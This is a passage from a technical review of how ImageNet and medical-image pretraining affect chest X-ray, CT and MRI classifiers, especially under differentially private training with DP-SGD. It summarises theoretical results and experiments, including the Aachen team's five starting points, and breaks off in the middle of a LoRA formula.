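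The most thorough recent comparison under full fine-tuning is by Kršul and colleagues, published in October 2026. They compared ImageNet weights with weights from two medical collections. RadiologyNET has 1.9 million images in 36 groups assigned by software, and 54% of the images are CT. RadImageNet has 1.3 million images with 165 diagnostic labels, and about half of the images are MRI, with the rest ultrasound and CT. They tested five convolutional architectures on three tasks (classifying lung cancer types in CT, brain tumours in MRI, and fractures in X-rays) and ran every combination ten times.

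Pretraining on ImageNet gave the highest average F1 score in 12 of the 15 combinations of architecture and task. Pretraining on RadiologyNET did best in the other three, all on chest CT. The F1 score combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

| Architecture, on chest CT | Random weights | ImageNet | RadiologyNET | RadImageNet |
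|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 91.3 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| InceptionV3 | 80.2 | 88.7 | 83.8 | 32.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 91.3 | 17.0 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 29.6 | 90.6 | 91.9 | no weights available |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 12.5 | 66.5 | 85.5 | no weights available |

Chest CT had the least training data and most closely matched RadiologyNET. In-domain weights plausibly help most under those conditions, but Kršul and colleagues did not vary the two separately and call the link a hypothesis.

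The RadImageNet failures are probably weak evidence about medical pretraining. DenseNet121 did worse with RadImageNet weights than with random weights on all three tasks, and on the brain scans it failed in nine of ten runs. The same architecture trained normally from the other weights. The team suspects the weights file or the training settings, since every network used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the RadImageNet weights. Earlier results also conflict. RadImageNet's creators reported that it beat ImageNet on eight tasks, but a later replication found ImageNet ahead on most of the tasks it examined.

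The test tasks are small and somewhat easy. The chest CT test set has about 190 images, so each image accounts for about half a point of accuracy. All ten runs used the same split, so they show how much results vary with the random seed but not with the choice of test images. On the brain scans, models pretrained on ImageNet scored about 99 and those pretrained on RadiologyNET scored 97 to 99. Neighbouring slices look alike, and after the team shrank the images, nine test slices were identical to training slices. The team moved those nine, but near-identical slices may remain on both sides of the split and inflate every score.

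On fractures, the F1 scores understate the difference between the pretrained weights. About 107 of the 612 test images show a fracture. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if F1 was calculated with "no fracture" as the positive class, and a model that always predicted "no fracture" would then score 90. ResNet-50 scored 93.4 with ImageNet weights and 92.3 with RadiologyNET weights. Based on the published precision and recall, it missed roughly 39 of the fractures with ImageNet weights and roughly 71 with RadiologyNET weights, a large difference in practice. Neither medical collection contains many ordinary X-rays.

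*ProtoCAM* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on a few breast ultrasound examples. Starting from ImageNet weights gave an F1 score of 91 and beat starting from RadImageNet weights by "a noticeable margin", although 29% of RadImageNet is ultrasound. The paper suggests that ImageNet's thousand varied categories force a network to learn more versatile features. It also suggests that RadImageNet consists mostly of images with sharp, high-contrast landmarks, which is hard to reconcile with how much ultrasound it contains.

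Medical pretraining does not always produce better features than ImageNet pretraining, even without fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Domain‐Specific Pretraining by Supervised or Self‐Supervised Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used pretrained models to choose which X-rays doctors should label first, so that a detector could learn from as few labels as possible. Two medical models failed to beat their ImageNet counterparts in six of eight experiments. Features that are good for recognizing disease are not necessarily good for picking a varied sample.

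### How many labels, and how many scans

Hospitals with plenty of labeled scans can often do without pretraining. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) evaluates several pretrained models fine-tuned to outline organs and tumours in CT. With 100 labeled scans, the pretrained models scored between 0.85 and 0.87 on organs, while the same design trained from scratch reached 0.82. For lung tumours, every pretrained model beat training from scratch even with 350 labeled cases. Organs look much the same from patient to patient, while tumours vary in size, shape and position, so harder targets such as tumours may need many more labels before pretraining stops mattering.

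Pretraining on a hospital's own unlabeled scans could reduce the need for expensive labels, but it works poorly when the archive is small. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* (Espis, Marzi and Diciotti, 2025) compared supervised training with self-supervised pretraining on the same images followed by fine-tuning, both starting from random weights. On three tasks with about 800 to 1,200 training images each, including pneumonia in chest X-rays, supervised training did better in most experiments, even when only some of the images had labels. The two self-supervised methods tested can run on modest computers, so a larger effort might do better.

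In-domain pretraining needs many, varied images. RAD-DINO only matched MRM when Pérez-García and colleagues trained it on about as many images, but outperformed it when they used their larger collection. Among the seven findings in the table, RAD-DINO's biggest leads over the other models were on tuberculosis and scarred lungs. Fewer than 1% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, MRM's only source, mention either condition.

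The hospital with 12,000 chest X-rays can download a version of RAD-DINO trained only on public datasets. Researchers assembled those datasets over many years, and chest X-rays are among the few kinds of scan with public collections of that size. A hospital that works with a rarer kind of scan would need someone to open a large private archive before it could download a similar model.

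## Does privacy protection make a mismatch more costly?

Without privacy protection, a hospital can make up for badly matched features by fine-tuning every weight for as long as it likes. Under DP-SGD, extra training steps either weaken the privacy guarantee or require more noise, which lowers accuracy, so features that need a lot of fine-tuning should do more harm. But the usual alternative to a mismatched pretrained model is training from scratch, which the noise harms even more. The answer therefore depends on whether the hospital compares its mismatched model with a well-matched one or with no pretrained model at all.

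An example from language shows how badly training from scratch suffers. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) quotes earlier results for a model that turns table entries into sentences. The results are BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording matches sentences that people wrote.

| Starting point | No privacy protection | ε = 8 | Lost to privacy |
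|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained on public web text | 69.5 | 63.2 | 6.3 |
| Random weights | 65.7 | 24.3 | 41.5 |
| Gain from pretraining | 3.7 | 38.9 | |

Pretraining added about 4 points without privacy and 39 points at ε = 8, a lenient privacy budget. Ganesh and colleagues doubt that the ordinary benefits of transfer can explain a tenfold difference.

### Why the early steps matter most

They propose an explanation based on the shape of the loss. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the model's weights. A deep network's landscape has many valleys, some much deeper than others. Training first moves the weights into a valley and then down to its floor. Near a random starting point, the slope toward a good valley is slight, so the noise in DP-SGD can easily push the weights toward a bad one. Inside a valley, the slope is more consistent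 and the noise does less harm.

Choosing among many options generally takes more data under differential privacy. For example, to find the k coins out of d that land heads most often, the number of flips needed per coin grows as log d without privacy and as √k · log d with it. Ganesh and colleagues compare the valleys to these coins.

The proof that public data can make the difference uses a loss function whose dimensions all depend on one whole number, p. The model has p⁴ coarse weights, which determine the valley, and p fine weights, which affect the loss only once the coarse weights are in the right region. The developer has p public examples and p² private ones. With p = 100, there are 100 public examples, 10,000 private examples, 100 million coarse weights and 100 fine weights.

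Learning either group of weights amounts to estimating an average. Without privacy, the error is about 1/n for n examples, however many weights there are. With privacy at ε = 1, it is about (number of weights)/n² + 1/n. The loss function also multiplies errors in the fine weights by p. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the errors are:

| | Coarse weights | Fine weights |
|---|---|---|
| p public examples | 1/p | p · 1/p = 1 |
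| p² private examples | p⁴/p⁴ = 1 | p · (p/p⁴ + 1/p²) ≈ 1/p |

An error of 1 means the model has learned nothing useful. Training only on private data fails on the coarse weights, while training only on public data fails on the fine ones. Pretraining on the public examples and then running DP-SGD on the private ones reduces the total error to about 1/p, or 0.01 in the example.

Ganesh and colleagues extend the theorem to public data from another distribution. The developer may now have any amount of public data, but that data contains no information about the fine weights, so the developer cannot solve the private task with it alone. Pretraining followed by DP-SGD still reaches an error of about 1/p.

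This is encouraging for the hospital, but the result depends on where the mismatch lies. In the construction, public and private data have the same coarse weights and differ only in the fine weights. The private dataset is too small to determine the coarse weights but can easily determine the fine ones. The theorem does not cover cases where web photographs lead an X-ray model into a poor valley. It also does not show that public data is indispensable, because a large enough private dataset would suffice. Ganesh and colleagues read the theorem as a statement about how much private data a little public data can save.

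Ganesh and colleagues tested whether early training is the sensitive part. In one experiment, they treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and 58,000 as private, and varied how many of 200 passes through the public images came before private training and how many came after. Accuracy was highest when all the passes came before, though the benefit had mostly levelled off after 100. The result was the same with 20,000 public images from CINIC-10 and 30 passes. They call CINIC-10 out-of-distribution, but it has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, so the mismatch is small.

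Another experiment used no public data and reduced the noise in either the first or the last pass through the private images. Reducing it in the first pass gave 54.0% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 52.0% for the last pass. At ε = 1, the difference was only 0.4 points, about the size of the run-to-run error.

A third experiment compared the valleys that three speech-recognition models reached after training on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. One model trained without privacy on all the data, one trained privately from scratch, and one pretrained on a tenth of the data, treated as public, before training privately on the rest. The pretrained model reached the same valley as the non-private one. The private model trained from scratch reached a different valley, separated by a ridge, and was about 2.6 times as far from the non-private model as the pretrained one was. Because the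 public tenth came from the same collection as the private data, this experiment does not test the effect of a mismatch.

### Tests on tissue and satellite images

Thaker and colleagues tested a large mismatch by adapting a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B to three datasets on which its zero-shot accuracy was low. The datasets were PatchCamelyon, the lymph-node dataset; fMoW, which has satellite images of 62 kinds of site, such as airports; and RESISC45, which has aerial images of 45 kinds of scene. The table gives the accuracy without privacy protection.

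| | PatchCamelyon | fMoW | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.2% | 1.64% | 56.3% |
| Training from scratch | 78.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Linear probing | 83.5% | 42.1% | 91.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 58.2% | 93.6% |

Zero-shot accuracy on PatchCamelyon and fMoW is no better than guessing, but a single linear layer trained on the same model's features does far better. The features therefore contain useful information that the model doesn't use when it matches images to captions.

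With ε between 0.3 and 5, linear probing and full fine-tuning both beat private training from scratch on all three datasets, and probing did best. Training from scratch classified only about 10% of the fMoW and RESISC45 images correctly when ε was small. Probing beat training from scratch by up to 67 points.

On PatchCamelyon, the only medical dataset of the three, the lead was at most 4 points. PatchCamelyon is large and has only two classes, and private training from scratch already did fairly well on it. The biggest gains came from satellite and aerial images, so they are weaker evidence about hospital scans.

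fMoW is the dataset on which privacy made the mismatch most costly. Without privacy, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by 16 points, a sign that the pretrained features needed reworking. With privacy, full fine-tuning did worse than probing, so that gain was out of reach. In the charts that Thaker and colleagues published, private accuracy on fMoW stays below 40% at every ε. On PatchCamelyon and RESISC45, probing was already within 2 points of full fine-tuning or ahead of it, and privacy took away little that reworking the features could have provided.

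The training settings may have exaggerated the advantage of probing. All the experiments used batches of 32 images, whereas private training usually works better with much larger ones. Larger batches might have helped full fine-tuning and training from scratch.

Thaker and colleagues also repeated the linear probes with a CLIP model pretrained on 14 million images instead of 2 billion. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of private training from scratch on all three datasets. In a 2025 review, Bao and Bindschaedler still considered it unclear whether public pretraining helps private image tasks when the public and private data differ greatly, though language models appeared to cope better with private text unlike their pretraining data.

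### What a shared subspace is worth

Thaker and colleagues explain their results with a simplified model in which the learner predicts a number instead of a class. Each image arrives as a list of d numbers, x. A task has a labeling rule, which is a list of d weights, w. The label y is the sum of the products of the numbers and their weights, plus some random noise:

y = x · w + noise.

A learner without public data has to estimate all d weights from its private examples. Thaker and colleagues assume that the rules for all tasks, public and private, are combinations of the same k basic rules, where k is much smaller than d. In geometric terms, every w lies in the same k-dimensional subspace. The private rule can be any combination of the basic rules, including one that resembles no public task, so public data alone may be useless for the private task. Their algorithm has three steps:

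1. Estimate the subspace from many public tasks.
2. Project each private example onto the estimated subspace, which reduces it from d numbers to k.
3. Use a variant of DP-SGD to fit k weights to the private labels.

This resembles linear probing on the features of a pretrained network.

For n private examples, the error of private training from scratch is about

d/n + d² ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²).

The term d/n is the ordinary error from estimating d weights from n examples, and it applies without privacy too. The other term is the error from the noise added for privacy. An example made of d numbers has a gradient of length about √d, so the noise added to each weight to hide it must also grow with √d. Squaring that noise and summing over d weights gives d².

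With the public subspace, d becomes k in both terms, but a new term appears:

k/n + k² ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²) + γ².

Here γ is an upper limit on the sine of the largest angle between the subspace estimated from public data and the true one. It is 0 only if the two coincide, and 1 if the estimate misses some direction completely. The projection discards whatever part of the private rule lies outside the estimated subspace. For a rule of length 1, the discarded part has length at most γ, so it increases the squared error by at most γ².

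Suppose that d = 512, the number of features in the CLIP model, k = 16, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so that ln(1/δ) is about 11.5. With 2,000 private examples, training from scratch has an error of 512/2,000 + 512² · 11.5/2,000², which is 0.26 + 0.75, or about 1.0. With the public subspace, the error is 0.008 + 0.0007 + γ², or about 0.009 + γ². The table repeats the calculation for larger datasets, including the hospital's 12,000 X-rays. The last column gives the value of γ below which the public subspace would have the lower error if there were no privacy protection.

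| Private examples | Error from scratch | Error with public subspace | Public subspace wins if γ is below | Same limit without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.009 + γ² | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 12,000 | 0.064 | 0.0014 + γ² | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 0.033 | 0.0008 + γ² | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 200,000 | 0.0026 | 0.0001 + γ² | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the pattern is more informative than the exact limits. With 2,000 examples, even a very poor public subspace does no worse than training from scratch, which learns almost nothing. With 200,000, the public subspace has to be within about 3 degrees of the true one to do as well as training from scratch. Privacy protection makes a mismatched start more useful when data is scarce, because noise harms an estimate of 512 weights far more than an estimate of 16. With 200,000 examples, the privacy terms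 are so small that the limit is the same with and without protection.

More private data cannot reduce the γ² term. If γ = 0.3, the error never falls below 0.09, however many patients the hospital adds, and training from scratch already does better with 12,000 examples. Thaker and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no private algorithm that searches only within the estimated subspace can avoid the γ² term in the worst case.

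More public data can lower the floor. Reducing γ to a given value takes about dk²/γ² public examples, which is 4 million for γ = 0.18 and 52 million for γ = 0.05. Web collections are larger than that, but the calculation assumes that the public tasks are diverse enough to cover all k directions. If no task on the web depends on the fine texture of cells, for example, more photographs would not help the model find that direction.

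A simulation with d = 25 and k = 5 behaved as the theory predicts. At ε = 1.1, raising the number of public examples from 500 to 2,000 brought the error close to what it would be with the true subspace. Beyond that, estimating the subspace more precisely helped less and less, because privacy noise became the main source of error.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, the inputs of every task come from the same bell-shaped distribution. Thaker and colleagues change only the labeling rule, so their theorem covers an extreme concept shift but no covariate shift. The theorem would describe the hospital's situation only if X-rays and holiday photographs followed the same distribution. The experiments on tissue and satellite images are a more realistic test because they change both the images and the labels.

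The shared subspace is also an assumption. Thaker and colleagues offer partial support for it using CLIP's features for the PatchCamelyon images. Most of the variation in the features lies in relatively few directions, and a linear probe on the features is fairly accurate. These results suggest that a few directions are enough to describe tissue images reasonably well, but they don't establish that the labeling rules of web tasks and medical tasks share those directions. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is a crude stand-in for a neural network.

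### Reworking the features under noise

The way past the γ² floor is to let the features change, which means training more of the network on private data. Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, analyse what that costs in a two-layer linear network. Let r be the error that would remain if someone trained the best possible last layer on the pretrained features, so that r is large when the features fit the task badly. After long training with noise of strength σ, the expected loss of linear probing is at most about

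r + kσ²,

where k is the number of features. Their limit for full fine-tuning has no r, because training can change the features, but its noise term grows with the number of inputs d instead of k.

Poor features therefore favour full fine-tuning, and strong noise favours linear probing. A hospital with mismatched features and a strict privacy budget has both problems. Ke and colleagues caution that they have only upper bounds on the two losses, so their theory does not prove that either method is better in a given case.

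The experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10 at several noise levels. They also tested probing for the first half of training and fine-tuning the whole network for the second half.

| Noise strength σ | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.3 | 61.1% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
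| 1.0 | 60.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |

Full fine-tuning was the best method without noise and the worst with strong noise. Linear probing lost about 21 points at the lowest noise level and little more as the noise increased. Combining the two worked best at intermediate noise levels. The methods ranked in roughly the same order with other networks and pairs of photograph datasets.

The collapse is avoidable, since De and colleagues did far better at ε = 1 with the same two datasets. Ke and colleagues used batches of only 64 images, which probably made their results worse. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are also similar, so their experiment shows how noise limits fine-tuning but not how much that limit matters when the pretrained features fit the private data badly.

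### When pretraining can be worse than nothing

Thaker and colleagues give the private learner a new last layer that retains nothing from the old tasks. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (March 2026) reaches less optimistic conclusions for a model that keeps what it learned about the old classes.

The network sorts images into two classes. Each image has two patches. One contains a pattern that identifies the class, u₁ or u₂, and the other contains only random noise. The pretrained network already responds to u₁ as a sign of class 1 and to u₂ as a sign of class 2. In the private data, both patterns have rotated by an angle θ:

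u₁′ = cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂

u₂′ = cos θ · u₂ − sin θ · u₁

At 0°, the private data matches the pretraining data. At 90°, an image of class 1 contains the pattern the network learned to treat as class 2.

The test loss after private fine-tuning is at most the sum of three parts: the pretrained network's starting loss, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as training continues; an error due to the limited number of examples; and an error due to the privacy noise. The starting loss increases with θ. Without privacy, a developer could train until the starting loss no longer mattered. Under a fixed privacy budget, more steps mean more noise, so training longer to offset a high starting loss increases the error from noise.

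Under the paper's formula, a network that responds to a learned pattern with strength 4, for example, has a starting loss of 0.02 at 0°, 0.38 at 45° and 1.2 at 67.5°, ignoring the noise patches. Beyond about 55°, the starting loss exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, which is the loss of a network that has learned nothing and gives the two classes equal odds. Private fine-tuning can then end with a worse result than training from scratch, but the analysis does not prove that it must, because it gives only an upper limit on the loss.

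This seems to contradict Thaker and colleagues because the two models let the developer change different things. The rotated patterns still lie in the plane that u₁ and u₂ define. By Thaker and colleagues' measure, the subspace has not moved, so γ would be 0 at every angle, and a new last layer could learn the new meaning of the two directions. In the two-layer network, the last layer is fixed, so the developer can correct the old associations only by changing the features under noise. Developers usually attach a new last layer, which reduces the danger in practice, but they would still face a problem if the private data depended on patterns that pretraining had missed.

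The paper also tests rotation on real images at ε = 3. The researchers pretrained networks on upright images, rotated the test set images, and used some of the rotated images for private fine-tuning and the rest for testing.

| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
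| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

ResNet-18 was the most accurate network on upright CIFAR-10 images and the least accurate on images rotated by 45° or more. But rotating the images is a covariate shift, because a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat, whereas the rotation in the theory makes one class look like the other. The paper also gives no results for non-private fine-tuning or for private training from scratch on the rotated images. The results therefore don't show how much of the drop comes from privacy, or whether pretraining ever did harm. A small convolutional network trained privately from scratch on upright CIFAR-10 images reached 58% accuracy, higher than the pretrained network at 45°, but it had at least five times as many private images.

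### How the loss grows with the mismatch

Public pretraining helps more when the public data is closer to the private data, as Chen and colleagues note, but it is harder to measure whether privacy widens the difference. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* provides some evidence. Replacing features from a network pretrained on ImageNet with features from a much larger one pretrained on JFT improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 more at ε = 1 than at ε = 8. Better features therefore helped more under stricter privacy, but all these datasets consist of web photographs, so the result does not directly test a shift to a domain such as medical imaging.

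Tobaben and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned the same vision transformer, pretrained on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet, on datasets with different transfer difficulty (TD). TD is the percentage of accuracy lost when only the last layer is trained. The table gives the best accuracy they reached with 100 images per class.

| Private dataset | TD | No privacy protection | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
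|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 98.0% | 96.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.8 | 91.6% | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 52.9 | 91.2% | 53.4% | 17.0% |

Without privacy, the model was only 7 points less accurate on house numbers than on CIFAR-10, because full fine-tuning could rework the features. At ε = 1, it was 74 points less accurate. Privacy made this mismatch reduce accuracy far more, at least with 1,000 private images. With 5,000 private images, the best accuracy on house numbers rose to 84.4% at ε = 8 but only to 43.7% at ε = 1.

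Tobaben and colleagues also calculated how many more images private training needs to match the accuracy of non-private training. It needed about 30 times as many at ε = 1 and 6 times as many at ε = 8, and these factors hardly depended on the difficulty of the transfer. Privacy therefore seems to add far more images to the requirement for a hard task, which needs more data to begin with. If one task took 100 images without privacy and another took 10,000, the first would need about 3,000 at ε = 1 and the other about 300,000. The estimate comes from matching models trained on only 5 or 10 images per class, some of which did little better than guessing on house numbers.

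Some methods adapt the features without training every weight. Tobaben and colleagues tried FiLM, which adjusts only the scale and offset of certain values inside the network. In a ResNet-50, it trains 11,648 weights in addition to the last layer, fewer than 0.05% of the total. With 5,000 house-number images at ε = 8, the transformer reached 83.7% with FiLM, 84.4% with full fine-tuning and 46.3% with only the last layer trained. At ε = 1, FiLM led with 43.7%, against 33.5% for full fine-tuning and 31.1% for the last layer. Across 19 datasets with 1,000 images each, FiLM's advantage over training only the last layer grew with transfer difficulty and with ε. At ε = 1, training only the last layer was better on several datasets.

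The two medical datasets in that collection had low transfer difficulty (3.8 for PatchCamelyon and 0.2 for retinal photographs), and a pretrained ResNet-50 with a new last layer lost little accuracy to privacy protection on either. At ε = 1, it scored 77.6% on PatchCamelyon, compared with 81.2% without privacy, and 73.2% on the retinal photographs, compared with 75.2%. The retinal result is almost meaningless, because about 73% of the photographs show no disease and a model that labeled every one healthy would score about the same. The PatchCamelyon result is more informative, because with 1,000 private images and ε = 1, the pretrained network was about as accurate as a network that Thaker and colleagues trained from scratch on the full dataset without privacy, which scored 78.2%. The low transfer difficulty may partly reflect the small sample, though.

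## What happens when medical imaging models are trained privately?

The first strong results on hospital scans came in 2023, when Berrada and colleagues applied the method they had used on photographs to chest X-rays. They pretrained NFNet-F0, a network with 72 million weights, on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet. Then they fine-tuned all its weights with DP-SGD on CheXpert and, separately, on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the AUROC averaged over several findings.

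| Private dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network, no privacy | Best published result, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.34 | 89.24 | 89.97 | 93.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.40 | 79.53 | 81.14 | 84.04 |

At ε = 8, private training lowered performance by less than a point on CheXpert and by 1.6 points on MIMIC-CXR. At ε = 1, the drops were 3.6 and 4.7 points. The method relied on a network without batch normalization, a common component that mixes information between the images in a batch and so breaks the per-image accounting of DP-SGD. It also relied on batches of 4,096 images, which require a lot of compute. The private CheXpert run at ε = 8 took about 42 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, compared with one hour without privacy.

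Berrada and colleagues concluded that private fine-tuning can work even without public data close to the private task. On X-rays, they found that fine-tuning the whole network clearly beat training only the last layer, which they attributed to the large shift from photographs to X-rays. Thaker and colleagues found that training only the last layer did better on tissue and satellite images, but they used batches of only 32.

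The experiment did not include a private model trained from scratch, as Tramèr and colleagues noted, even though Raghu and colleagues had found that ImageNet weights helped little on CheXpert in non-private training. It also did not include a network pretrained on X-rays, which would have shown how much the mismatch hurt performance.

### Five starting points for one network

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* includes both comparisons. A team led from RWTH Aachen University in Germany took one design, a ConvNeXt-Small with 49.5 million weights, and began private training from five sets of weights:

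- random weights, which means training from scratch
- weights pretrained on ImageNet with labels
- DINOv3 weights, pretrained on web images without labels
- weights pretrained on 153,255 labeled chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR
- weights pretrained on the same X-rays, but with DP-SGD protecting the patients in them

The team fine-tuned each model on five other chest X-ray datasets from four countries, with 591,884 images in total. They trained once without privacy and once at each of four privacy budgets (ε ≤ 1, 3, 6 and 9), for a total of 125 runs. Every model predicts the same five labels: atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, and no finding. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the labels and datasets.

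| Starting point | ε ≤ 1 | No privacy protection |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 52.1 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet | 66.8 | 84.6 |
| DINOv3 | 73.2 | 85.7 |
| X-rays, pretrained privately | 77.2 | 84.4 |
| X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 82.1 | 87.1 |

Without privacy, the four pretrained networks score within 3 points of each other, much as in earlier comparisons of pretraining on photographs and on medical images. With private training at ε ≤ 1, their scores span 15 points. The lead of ordinary X-ray pretraining over ImageNet grows from 2.6 points to 15.3, because the ImageNet model loses 17.8 points and the X-ray model loses only 5.1. The theory of noisy training predicts this pattern when pretrained features match the private data poorly.

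A gap of 15 points matters in a clinic. At ε ≤ 1, the model pretrained on X-rays detected 78% of positive cases on average and raised a false alarm on 28% of negative ones, compared with 67% and 41% for the model pretrained on ImageNet.

The gap also depends on how many images the hospital has:

| Private dataset | Training images | ImageNet, ε ≤ 1 | X-rays, ε ≤ 1 | X-ray lead, ε ≤ 1 | X-ray lead, no privacy |
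|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 12,000 | 59.4 | 90.5 | 31.1 | 5.8 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 77,870 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 14.5 | 3.3 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 79,697 | 74.9 | 84.6 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| CheXpert (US) | 115,458 | 67.2 | 78.0 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 137,902 | 73.2 | 83.5 | 10.3 | 0.6 |

VinDr-CXR has as many training images as the hospital in the running example. At ε ≤ 1, that hospital's detector would be only somewhat better than guessing if it started from ImageNet weights. Starting from DINOv3 weights would raise the score to 77.9, compared with 90.5 for X-ray weights. Relaxing the privacy budget to ε ≤ 9 raises the ImageNet model's score to 76.4 and the X-ray model's to 91.2.

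The scores for training from scratch are probably too low. Without privacy, the randomly initialized network reached only 64.9 on CheXpert, while the ResNet-50 that Matsoukas and colleagues trained from scratch on the same dataset reached 79.6. The labels and test images differ, but the two teams' networks pretrained on ImageNet scored similarly, at 81.8 and 80.0. The Aachen team used the same small learning rate and 20 passes through the data for all non-private runs, which suits a pretrained network better than a randomly initialized one. The comparison therefore exaggerates what pretraining adds without privacy, and may also do so with privacy.

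The team ran each of the 125 configurations only once and estimated uncertainty by resampling the test images, which does not capture the randomness of DP-SGD. Variation between runs could explain differences of a point or two, but is unlikely to explain differences of 10 or 30 points.

### Protecting the patients in the pretraining data

Private fine-tuning does not protect the people in the pretraining data, who in MIMIC-CXR are patients. The fifth starting point addresses this because it was also pretrained privately, with ε = 7.93 and δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶.

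Protecting the pretraining data lowered the score by about 5 points when the fine-tuning was also private, and by 2.7 points when it was not. With private fine-tuning, the privately pretrained network still scored higher than the ImageNet one in all 20 combinations of dataset and privacy budget. It scored higher than DINOv3 in 18 and trailed it by at most 0.3 points in the other two, both on UKA-CXR. Without private fine-tuning, it trailed DINOv3 on every dataset. It is therefore most useful to a hospital that also fine-tunes privately to protect its own patients' data.

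These guarantees, like those of Berrada and colleagues, cover single images. Patients in the CheXpert set the Aachen team used have 2.7 images each on average, so their protection as patients is weaker than the stated ε. The team left patient-level protection to future work, partly because VinDr-CXR does not record which images belong to the same patient.

### How much of the lead comes from the images?

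The X-ray network differed from the others in more than the domain of its pretraining images, the factor credited in the paper's title. The team pretrained it on the same five labels it later had to predict and kept its final layer, whereas the ImageNet and DINOv3 networks got a new, untrained final layer. The X-ray network could therefore already predict those labels before it was trained on any private images.

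This advantage is greatest for rare findings. Only 51 of the 12,000 VinDr-CXR training images show atelectasis. DP-SGD limits how much a model can learn from each one, but the X-ray network had already learned to recognize the finding from MIMIC-CXR.

The training records suggest that the private images sometimes added little. At ε ≤ 1, the X-ray network peaked after two passes through the data on VinDr-CXR and one on PadChest, while the ImageNet network needed about 40 on each. On CheXpert, the privately pretrained X-ray network peaked after a single pass at every privacy budget, and its score fell from 72.9 at ε ≤ 1 to 72.5 at ε ≤ 9. The team's explanation is that noisy training can degrade a good starting point faster than it improves it.

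Tramèr and colleagues raised a similar objection to CIFAR-10, where a model scored almost as well with no private data. Settling whether the same is true of X-rays would require the pretrained X-ray network's score before any fine-tuning (ε = 0), which the published results do not include.

The team acknowledges two other limits. In private runs, it fully fine-tuned the networks pretrained on X-rays at half the learning rate of the others, so either the pretraining or the learning rate could explain a difference in results. It also had no ConvNeXt pretrained on X-rays without labels, which would have separated the effect of the image type from that of the pretraining task. Dataset size similarly complicates the comparison of training objectives. DINOv3 beat ImageNet pretraining by 6.4 points at ε ≤ 1, but its pretraining used over a thousand times as many images and a different method.

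In a companion paper, *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, some of the same researchers (Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether private training damages a network's features or only the final layer's use of them. They trained networks privately, froze them, and fitted a new linear layer to the frozen features. The table gives the AUROC on PadChest for each starting point at the strictest privacy budget tested.

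| Starting point | ε | Network's own final layer | New layer on the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 74.5 | 82.5 |
| DINOv3 | 0.7 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays | 0.7 | 83.9 | 87.2 |

Without privacy, the two columns would differ by at most 0.2 points. With privacy, the features contain information that the private final layer does not use. Replacing that layer with the new one cuts the lead of X-ray pretraining over ImageNet pretraining from 9.4 points to 4.7, so about half of the lead at this privacy budget came from the final layer. The other half came from the features, and it is still larger than the 1.6-point lead that X-ray features have without privacy. The choice of pretraining images therefore seems to matter more under privacy, though less than the headline scores suggest.

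The unused information was greatest for pneumonia, where the new layer added 10 to 11 points for all three initializations. Fitting the new layer uses the private images again, so a hospital cannot adopt this fix as is. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues leave the resulting privacy loss to later work.

They also measured how far the features moved during training and how many directions they varied along. Neither reliably predicted the final AUROC. Across 27 private models on three datasets, the rank correlations were −0.12 and −0.07.

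### Training fewer weights

A hospital can reduce the total noise by training fewer weights. The Aachen team tried two ways of doing this on VinDr-CXR and CheXpert. One trains only the final layer, with 3,845 weights. The other, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the network and adds small trainable matrices to many of its layers. If a frozen layer computes W₀x, the adapted layer computes

W₀x + (α/r) · B(Ax),

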